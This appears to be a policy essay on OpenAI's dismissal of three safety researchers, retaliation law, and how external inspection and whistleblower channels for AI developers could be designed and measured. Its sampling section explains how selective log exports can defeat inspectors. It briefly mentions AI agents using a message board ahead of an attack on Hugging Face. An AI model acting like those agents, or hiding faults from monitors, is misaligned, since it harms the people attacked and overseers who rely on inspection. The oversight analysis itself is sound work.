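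On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni posted a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They deny leaking a story to The Information about models that would be harder to monitor. They mention rumours about a "board-level memo" that somebody had shared, and say OpenAI never raised this with them. They ask the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve monitorability, and to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups.

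OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the same statement, which Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. KJZZ reports that the company told NPR all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

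| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI dismiss them? | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| Are their three recommendations right? | Yes | Yes, "strongly" | Agreed |
| Why did it dismiss them? | For safety advocacy or outside contacts | For mishandling sensitive information | Disputed |
| Were the rules clear? | No, OpenAI was still writing them during the investigation | Yes | Disputed |
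| Was there a further breach? | They know of none | Yes, but it will not describe it | Undisclosed |
| Who made the decision? | They do not say | It does not say | Undisclosed |

OpenAI's remark about forgiving mistakes is hard to reconcile with Wang's account. If she opened one email by accident and reported it at once, she made the kind of mistake the company says it forgives. Either OpenAI does not believe her, or it has evidence of something else, or it is less forgiving than it says.

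Neither side had published decisive evidence by early December. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. It did not, and METR is one of the four organisations in OpenAI's assessment programme. All three researchers still joined the critics of the programme's terms. Early that month, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's Mark Chen said that Meinke had misrepresented the offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

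### How a court would judge it

American retaliation cases usually turn on five questions:

1. **Did the employee make a protected report?** The law has to cover both what the employee reported and who received it.
2. **Did the employer know?** The people behind the dismissal must have known or suspected that the employee had made the report.
3. **Did the employer harm the employee?** Dismissal counts, as do demotion and many lesser penalties.
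4. **Did the report help cause the harm?** In California, it only has to be one contributing factor.
5. **Would the employer have done the same anyway?** In California, the employer has to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

The last two questions allow for mixed motives. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the Supreme Court of California confirmed that an employee can win even if the employer also had a legitimate reason. If OpenAI found a real breach but would only have given the researcher a warning had they not raised concerns, the researcher should win. If OpenAI dismisses everyone who commits that breach, the company should win, even if a manager was glad to see the researcher go.

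On the public facts, the first question is the hardest for the researchers. Their letter describes research, advice and negotiations with other companies, but no specific report that OpenAI had broken the law or was creating a catastrophic danger. A public call to slow down AI does not count as one, and California's laws do not list METR among the recipients of such reports.

Private records could change this. Two of the three helped investigate a break-in at another company, and section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking that employees make as part of their job. If a researcher emailed a manager in August to say that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards, that might be enough. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes essentially the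 same allegation. The state has not yet proved its case, and the complaint does not mention the dismissals, but it would help a researcher argue that their suspicion of lawbreaking was reasonable.

OpenAI certainly knew that the three were critics, because they said so in public. A court would ask the narrower question of whether the people who decided on the dismissals knew about a protected report, and nobody has said who those people were. The third question is easy to answer, since all three lost their jobs.

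The evidence on whether the dismissals were retaliation is mixed. METR published its findings in late August, about five weeks before the dismissals, and two of the dismissed researchers say OpenAI mentioned their outside contacts when it dismissed them. But the timing would also fit a leak inquiry. Signing the pacing petition cannot explain much by itself, because hundreds of OpenAI employees signed it and the company dismissed three people. A sceptic could answer that dismissing three prominent critics is enough to frighten the rest.

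OpenAI's defence depends on evidence it has kept private. A court would also have to consider each researcher separately. It could rule for Wang and against Korbak, or the reverse, because Wang's case is about an inbox and Korbak's is about conversations with METR.

Korbak's case is particularly hard to judge because the conversations alleged to be misconduct may also have been his safety work. If he gave METR a document that nobody had cleared, OpenAI could call it a breach even if he considered it part of his job. A judge would have to examine the document and the rules in force on the day he sent it.

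### The evidence that would help

| Evidence | Would suggest discipline | Would suggest retaliation | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | A specific rule, act and date, recorded before the dismissal | Vague reasons, or reasons that changed later | Korbak says he got nothing in writing |
| Similar breaches | OpenAI dismissed others for the same thing | Others got a warning or nothing | Nothing |
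| Who decided | People with no stake in the researchers' work | Someone whose decisions they had criticised | Nothing |
| Timing | The inquiry began when OpenAI discovered a breach | It began after a complaint, or OpenAI had long tolerated the conduct | The rough date of the dismissals, but not when the inquiry began |
| Rules on outside evaluators | A written rule already forbade the conversation | OpenAI wrote or tightened the rule afterwards | Each side describes the rules differently |

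How OpenAI treated similar breaches would probably be the most informative evidence. Staff had warned for years that too many people could see OpenAI's internal documents, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which cites Reuters. When access is that loose, many employees have probably seen or shared something they shouldn't have. A company could then find a real breach by almost anyone it wanted to dismiss, and the breach alone would not explain why it chose that person.

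OpenAI also has good reasons to be strict. In October, the authorities arrested one of its engineers for allegedly hiding a recording device in a meeting room used by the company's leaders. No public evidence connects that case to the three researchers, but a company that faces spying has to act on some unauthorised disclosures.

METR also holds some of the evidence, since it knows what Korbak told it. It declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. An inspection agreement could let inspectors privately confirm to an independent reviewer what an employee gave them, without having to side publicly against the company that grants them access.

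### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. The year before, he had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, and he later shared it with board members. By his account, the "leak" was a planning document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He says this was normal at the time, and that OpenAI told him the security memo was why it fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure. thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, adds another possible motive: Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign.

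In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who worked on the rules for its products. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised.

Aschenbrenner's case resembles Balesni's more closely than Beiermeister's does. Both Aschenbrenner and Balesni say they removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders and that they followed the norms of the time. Beiermeister's case had nothing to do with confidential information, so to judge it a reviewer would have to look at how OpenAI handled other discrimination complaints rather than at its records on leaks.

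Former OpenAI employees see a pattern, and one of them, Girish Sastry, wrote that the company "has been here many times". The repetition justifies a closer look, but these cases cannot show how often OpenAI retaliates, because journalists mostly hear about disputed dismissals. A reviewer with access to the personnel files could list everyone OpenAI has caught mishandling information since 2024 and check whether those who had raised concerns got harsher penalties.

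### Why staff might stop talking to inspectors

Other employees do not know which explanation is true either, but they have to decide what is safe to say. Even if OpenAI dismissed the three fairly, for a serious breach it cannot describe, a cautious engineer may still conclude that talking to METR is dangerous. Wang warned her former colleagues that they "could be next, without being told why".

Nobody has measured this effect, and the people describing it are mostly the three researchers and outside commentators. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dispute, which could be a sign of fear, but employees also have ordinary reasons not to discuss colleagues' dismissals in public. The anonymous staff survey that the Future of Life Institute recommends would be better evidence if the company repeated it after any future dismissals.

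The terms of OpenAI's assessment programme could add to the problem. Apollo cannot publish anything staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the findings (Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Infobae reports that Apollo must also keep a record of formal conversations. An employee who tells Apollo about a manager's mistake can expect the company to hear about it when Apollo asks for confirmation.

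Under these terms, unlike under the arrangement Korbak describes, an employee on OpenAI's approved list at least knows that the company has authorised the conversation. A better policy would keep that certainty and let far more people talk.

### Permission in writing

The company should give everyone who works with inspectors a short written permission before the first meeting. The permission should name the inspectors, the subjects the employee may discuss, and the few things that remain off limits, such as model weights or customers' data. It should also name someone who can settle unclear cases within a day. The company should promise not to treat a conversation as a breach if the employee asked first and followed the answer, even if the company later changes the rule.

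OpenAI's existing *Raising Concerns Policy* does not do this. It bans retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies, including California's attorney general. But METR is not a government agency, and much of what Korbak told it may have been ordinary information for an investigation rather than a complaint.

Written permission would not have covered Wang's inbox, and some employees will break even clear rules, so the company also needs a fair way to decide on discipline. Before it dismisses an employee who works with inspectors or has recently raised a concern, someone outside that employee's chain of command should review the case. The employee should get the accusation in writing and a chance to answer it. The reviewer should compare the proposed penalty with earlier ones and ask who started the inquiry and why.

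As with appeals over safety reports, a board committee with its own outside lawyer would be a better choice than HR or the legal department. OpenAI already has a similar route for inspectors. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI could give the same right to employees who talk to Transluce.

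A company that suspects an employee of leaking cannot leave them logged in during a two-week review, but it can cut off their access the same day and keep paying them until the reviewer finishes. Their salary for that period is very little compared with what a frontier developer spends on a single training run.

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is reasonable, since the details could embarrass the employee or expose a secret. An independent reviewer could read the whole file in confidence and, if the employee agreed, publish only whether a written rule existed, whether the employee broke it, and whether others had received the same penalty. Colleagues would then know whether they could safely keep talking to inspectors.

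## Judging whether inspections and reporting channels work

Anthropic fixed flaws in its monitoring after METR found them, but nobody knows whether its own staff would have found the same flaws a month later. To measure the effect of inspections, researchers have to compare inspected organisations with similar uninspected ones, and there are too few frontier AI developers for that. There is better evidence on factories, prisons and company fraud, though only some of it applies to AI.

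### Safety inspections at work

California's workplace-safety agency randomly picks some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell 9.4% at inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 2.1% to 17.7% for the injury rate and 8.3% to 51.3% for the cost. The researchers found no evidence that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

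The comparison was less random than the study's title suggests. The researchers did not have the agency's list of candidates, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. Inspectors also had some say over which of the selected firms they visited. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the causal evidence as only "moderate". But it notes that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference less likely.

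The same team later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to choose among 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary from the study's funder, winning the lottery cut serious injuries by 3% over about four years, or 4% at workplaces that were actually inspected. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual cutoff for statistical significance. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. Part of the gap probably comes from how they treated the many workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected in a later year.

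Inspections probably make AI developers more careful too, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages. Workplace injuries are common enough to count, whereas the worst harm from an AI system may happen once or never. The evidence for the federal programme's effect was borderline even with more than 13,000 workplaces, so comparing the accident records of six AI developers would reveal almost nothing about whether inspections work.

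Johnson and colleagues estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most, and nearly as many by inspecting those with the most expected injuries. AI inspectors could likewise spend most of their time on the riskiest work, such as hacking tests run with safeguards turned off. They should still make some random checks, because a company would otherwise soon learn which areas they never visit.

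### Visits to prisons and police stations

Prisons and AI developers both control what visitors see, and the people inside may suffer for talking to visitors. Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's book *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016) covers 16 countries from 1985 to 2014. For each year, the researchers scored how well each country's laws and practices met international standards in four areas: detention, prosecution of torturers, complaints bodies, and monitoring by outside visitors. They compared these scores with a measure of how frequent, widespread and severe torture was.

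Good detention practice, such as telling a family where the detainee is and letting the detainee see a lawyer, had by far the strongest link with less torture. Prosecution came second and monitoring third, while complaints bodies had only a weak link. According to an International Law Observer summary of the research, complaints bodies had no detectable preventive effect, though they may still give individual victims a remedy.

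The case for monitoring is weaker than this ranking suggests. Once Carver and Handley controlled for democracy, armed conflict, wealth and population, only detention practice still had a fairly consistent link with less torture. Countries were also not randomly assigned to introduce monitoring. Monitoring improved far more than the other measures over the 30 years while torture declined on average, and the two trends may have had a common cause.

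Monitoring may also do more than the statistics suggest. Petersen (2018), in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, objects that the book did not analyse how the measures affect one another. Petersen was vice-chair of the UN subcommittee that visits prisons, so he has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound. If visits lead the police to let detainees see a lawyer, any resulting drop in torture will appear in the statistics as an effect of access to lawyers rather than of visits. APT's *Does torture prevention work?*, a summary from the organisation that commissioned the research, overstates the results. It says torture decreased in all 16 countries, although according to Petersen the researchers found none in Norway to begin with.

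The detailed findings are more useful for writing an inspection agreement. Among monitoring practices, monitors' freedom from punishment had the strongest link with less torture, followed by interviewing detainees, training monitors and publishing reports. The most useful legal power was the right to visit unannounced. Practice was much more strongly linked with less torture than written law was, so an AI developer's written promise of private interviews deserves little credit until inspectors have held such interviews.

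The poor result for complaints bodies is a reason to doubt the reporting forms that AI developers offer to outsiders. It is weaker evidence about internal reporting channels, because a detainee usually complains after the harm, whereas an engineer can report a dangerous test before it starts. The strong result for detention practice has a rough equivalent in AI, since a working sandbox protects people more directly than an inspector who later discovers that the sandbox failed.

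### What a random sample can reveal

Inspectors cannot read every record at an AI developer, so they have to sample. Suppose one record in 1,000 shows a fault, such as a serious alert that nobody reviewed. The chance that 3,000 randomly chosen records are all clean is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors who read that many have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of faulty records and n is the size of the sample.

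Inspectors can use the same arithmetic to work out what they can conclude if they find nothing. If they check 3,000 records and all are clean, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is faulty. For a smaller sample, this limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. When METR and Redwood checked 100 messages at OpenAI, even a perfect result could have ruled out only gaps larger than about 3%.

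These figures assume that every record is equally likely to be selected, that faults occur independently of one another, and that reviewers recognise every fault they see. To see what happens when an assumption fails, suppose a company has a million records, of which 1,000 are faulty.

| What the inspectors do | Chance of finding at least one fault |
|---|---|
| Read 3,000 records drawn at random from the full million | 95% |
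| Read the same sample, but recognise only half of the faults in it | 78% |
| Draw 3,000 records after the company has left out 100,000 from its hacking tests, which contain 900 of the faults | 28% |
| Read 30 complete test runs of 100 records each, when the faults fill ten entire runs and the other runs have none | 3% |

In the third case, the company may have exported the logs that were easiest to collect, without meaning to mislead anyone. The inspectors should first get a complete list of systems, check it against computing or billing records, and draw the sample themselves. In the last case, the inspectors have read 3,000 records, but from only 30 independently chosen runs. They would do better to read a few records from each of many runs.

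Random samples work well for finding routine failures, such as skipped reviews, but they are very unlikely to catch a single problem that could lead to disaster. If only one record in a million reveals the problem, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including that record. Inspectors would do better to check the riskiest areas and talk to people who may already know about the problem.

### Who exposes fraud

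The most quoted evidence that tips expose fraud is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked its members about cases they had investigated, and analysed 2,402 of them from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. External audit exposed about 2%, although outside auditors checked the accounts of 83% of the victims. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of all frauds. Most other tips came from customers and suppliers.

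Organisations with a hotline or similar channel lost a median of $100,000 per fraud and detected it after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. The channel may not explain the whole difference, because a company that sets one up is probably better run in other ways too.

Somebody discovered the fraud in all these cases, so the 43% is a share of detected frauds, not the chance that a fraud leads to a tip. A fraud is missing from the data if employees were too frightened to report it and nobody else noticed it.

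Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who first exposed 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles per case. They credit a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than the employee who later became famous for it. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator, 7%. The companies settled these cases without a verdict, so some may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

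Employees account for a smaller share of detected fraud in Dyck and colleagues' study than tips do in the ACFE report, largely because the two studies count different things. ACFE includes thefts that a company dealt with quietly after a customer's tip, while Dyck and colleagues include only scandals big enough to cause a shareholder lawsuit. Both studies support the idea that people who come across evidence in their daily work are an important check. That should apply at least as strongly to AI, where customers and suppliers cannot see internal tests and so cannot report problems as they do with fraud.

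In the same study, auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard made them more responsible for looking for fraud. People were also more suspicious of companies at the time, so the standard may not explain the whole increase. Still, the agreement with an AI inspector should make finding undisclosed problems part of the job, because an inspector who only has to confirm a list of documents will probably do no more. Auditors who exposed a fraud were also more likely to lose the client than those who didn't, the same pressure that corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat.

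### What reporting costs people

Of the employee whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues could identify, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The researchers found no sign that a 2002 law protecting corporate whistleblowers had led more employees to come forward, though their data end only two years after the law and would not show a slower effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that California's SB 53 will produce many reports just because it bans retaliation.

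In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and reporting harmed the careers of about half. The ranges allow for missing information. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, though a third or more also had a grudge.

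Only half of them first reported inside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report outside it. A company that ignores a concern should therefore not assume it will stay internal. Besides social pressure, the most common deterrents were fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act, each present in at least 40% of cases. Ganz and Koch consider this doubt the main deterrent. A developer can reduce it without any new law by telling staff what it changed after earlier reports.

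Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who kept quiet and people whose reports achieved nothing. Famous cases are also more likely to involve dramatic retaliation and less likely to involve anonymity, which only 13% of the sample sought. These biases make the percentages unreliable as forecasts for an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Whistleblower reports seem to help the authorities. ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes research in which a whistleblower's involvement was associated with faster enforcement and an 8.5% higher likelihood of financial penalties for the company. Whistleblowers may be more willing to come forward when the evidence is strong, which would make them look more helpful than they are.

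### Paying people who report

Some American laws pay whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, such as 15% to 30% under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. Dyck and colleagues tested the effect of rewards by comparing healthcare with other industries, because the government pays for much of healthcare and rewards are therefore more likely there. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for other differences between industries, though they could not account for all of them. Employees who won such cases collected $46.7 million on average.

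Rewards may also prevent some wrongdoing. Chicago Booth describes a study of state laws that pay whistleblowers, in which auditors' fees fell by about 5% for companies exposed to those laws. Auditors may have charged less because they thought fraud had become less likely.

Beri and Baker favour paying whistleblowers on balance, and suggest rewards at least as large as the SEC's, which are 10% to 30% of the penalty. One objection is that money attracts bad tips. They report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 people, but argue that bad tips do little damage if officials have enough staff to recognise them. Payment could also weaken moral motives, though the experimental evidence on this is mixed.

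That formula would not work well in California. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000. That is a little over half the median annual pay of an Anthropic engineer, according to self-reported figures cited by Ganz and Koch, and would hardly tempt someone who might lose their career and their shares. Reporting a danger that breaks no law would earn no reward, because there would be no fine. Beri and Baker recognise the problem of small fines and want penalties large enough to offset what a company gains by breaking the law.

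Paying a percentage of the fine also gives an employee a reason to wait while the violation, and the likely fine, gets bigger. In AI, waiting could be disastrous. A fixed payment for the first credible report of a serious danger would remove this incentive and could also cover dangers that break no law. An official with technical knowledge would have to decide which reports qualify. Inspectors should not be eligible, since finding problems is already their job and a payment could tempt them to save a finding for the government instead of telling the company at once.

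### The chance that anyone speaks up

Suppose five people know about a dangerous test and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If each person's chance of reporting is 30%, this rises to 83%. At 10% each, 17 people would have to know about the test to reach 83%. Making people less afraid to report can therefore achieve as much as letting many more of them see the evidence, and it doesn't require the company to share secrets more widely.

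Colleagues rarely decide independently, however, because they have the same manager, hear the same rumours and remember the same dismissals. Suppose half of all teams feel safe, and each member would report with a probability of 60%, while in the other half everyone is too afraid to report. The average probability is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of five people reports falls from 83% to 49%. In the frightened teams it is zero, however many people know. Each of the five may also assume that someone else has already reported the problem.

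Inspections can make up for some of this silence. If inspectors have a 28% chance of finding a problem and staff have a 41% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of these happens is 58%. But that calculation also assumes the two are independent, and staff who are too scared to use the company's channel will probably say little to inspectors either. Inspectors' best protection against this is evidence that does not depend on staff speaking up, such as logs that staff cannot edit.

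### Few reports: safety or silence?

A year without reported safety problems may reassure a manager even when problems exist and employees aren't reporting them. Suppose five people know about each problem at two companies. The first company has 20 problems, and each person who knows about one has a 30% chance of reporting it, so the company can expect to hear about 17 of them. The second has 40 problems, but each person has only a 2% chance of reporting, so it can expect to hear about four. Judged by reports alone, the second company would look about four times safer, although it has twice as many problems.

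Torture researchers have run into the same problem. Petersen mentions an existing scale on which torture appears much more common in the United Kingdom than in Ethiopia, because abuses are easier to document in an open country.

The best evidence on company channels comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. If the number of reports mainly reflected the number of problems, these companies should have had more and larger fines and more major lawsuits.

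*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the size of the effect found in an earlier version of the work. A company whose use of its reporting system was one standard deviation above average had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. The study was observational, so good management could explain both the additional reports and the fewer lawsuits. Consistent with that explanation, companies with weaker governance used their systems less.

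More than half of the reports in the study concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety. The result may not hold for reports about dangerous AI models, which are rarer and need technical staff to judge them. But it suggests that nobody should punish a developer for a rising number of reports. A regulator that scored companies on the total would give them a reason to discourage reporting.

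An outsider can learn more by comparing reports with what inspectors find. If inspectors uncover serious problems that several employees knew about and nobody had reported, employees were probably afraid to report or the channel was broken. If inspectors search thoroughly and find little, a low number of reports is more reassuring. A sudden drop in reports after a controversial dismissal would also be suspicious, unless the company had stopped the work that led to the reports.

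### Figures an outsider could ask for

Many of the numbers companies could publish are easy to improve without making anything safer, so investors, regulators and board members should ask for several of them together.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inspectors' requests that the company granted, and how quickly | Whether the inspectors could do their work | Inspectors may stop asking for things they expect the company to refuse |
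| Share of deliberately planted faults that the inspectors found | How much they miss | The faults may be too easy if the company chooses them |
| Share of recommendations that the company carried out, as confirmed by a later check | Whether inspections change anything | Inspectors may recommend only easy changes |
| AI safety reports per 100 staff, separate from personnel complaints | Whether people use the channel | A low figure may mean safety or silence |
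| Typical and longest time between a safety report and a decision on whether to pause the work | Whether the channel can stop an urgent danger | Staff may record a decision before anyone has looked at the evidence |
| Pay, promotions and departures among people who reported, compared with similar colleagues a year later | Retaliation too subtle for a lawsuit | It leaves out anonymous reporters, and small numbers could identify the rest |
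| For each serious incident, how many people knew of the danger beforehand and how many reported it | How likely staff are to speak up | People may not admit that they knew |

Comparing who knew about a danger with who reported it comes closest to measuring the probability in the earlier calculation. If ten people knew about the dangers behind a company's last few incidents and two reported them, the reporting rate was about 20%. The company should also record what happened to each report. Counting silent employees would have missed much of what went wrong at OpenAI, where staff had noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

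When the whistleblowers in the ACFE report went to a person instead of a hotline, they most often chose their direct supervisor. A developer that counts only the reports in its official system will miss these conversations, so an inspector should ask a sample of managers what concerns they have heard.

Planted faults would be a good way to test both inspections and reporting channels. An outsider could hide a few harmless unmonitored runs in a test system and see whether inspectors find them. Someone could also send a realistic report through the company's channel and time the response. The board would have to approve these tests in advance, and whoever runs them should reveal them before anyone stops valuable work or accuses a colleague.

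### A fair test inside one company

There are too few AI developers to compare those that are inspected with those that are not, but a large developer may have hundreds of test environments. Inspectors could choose half of these at random and inspect only those. A few months later, different inspectors who did not know which ones had been inspected could count the unmonitored runs and unread alerts in all of them. Any large difference between the two halves would probably be due to the inspections.

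Engineers would talk to each other, and some would fix environments that nobody had inspected. This would improve safety but make the inspections look less effective than they were. The company should also fix any serious danger immediately, wherever it is, even if this spoils the comparison. A trial like this could show within a year whether inspections reduce ordinary faults, but not whether they prevent catastrophes, because that depends on how often catastrophes begin with the kind of fault that inspectors can count.
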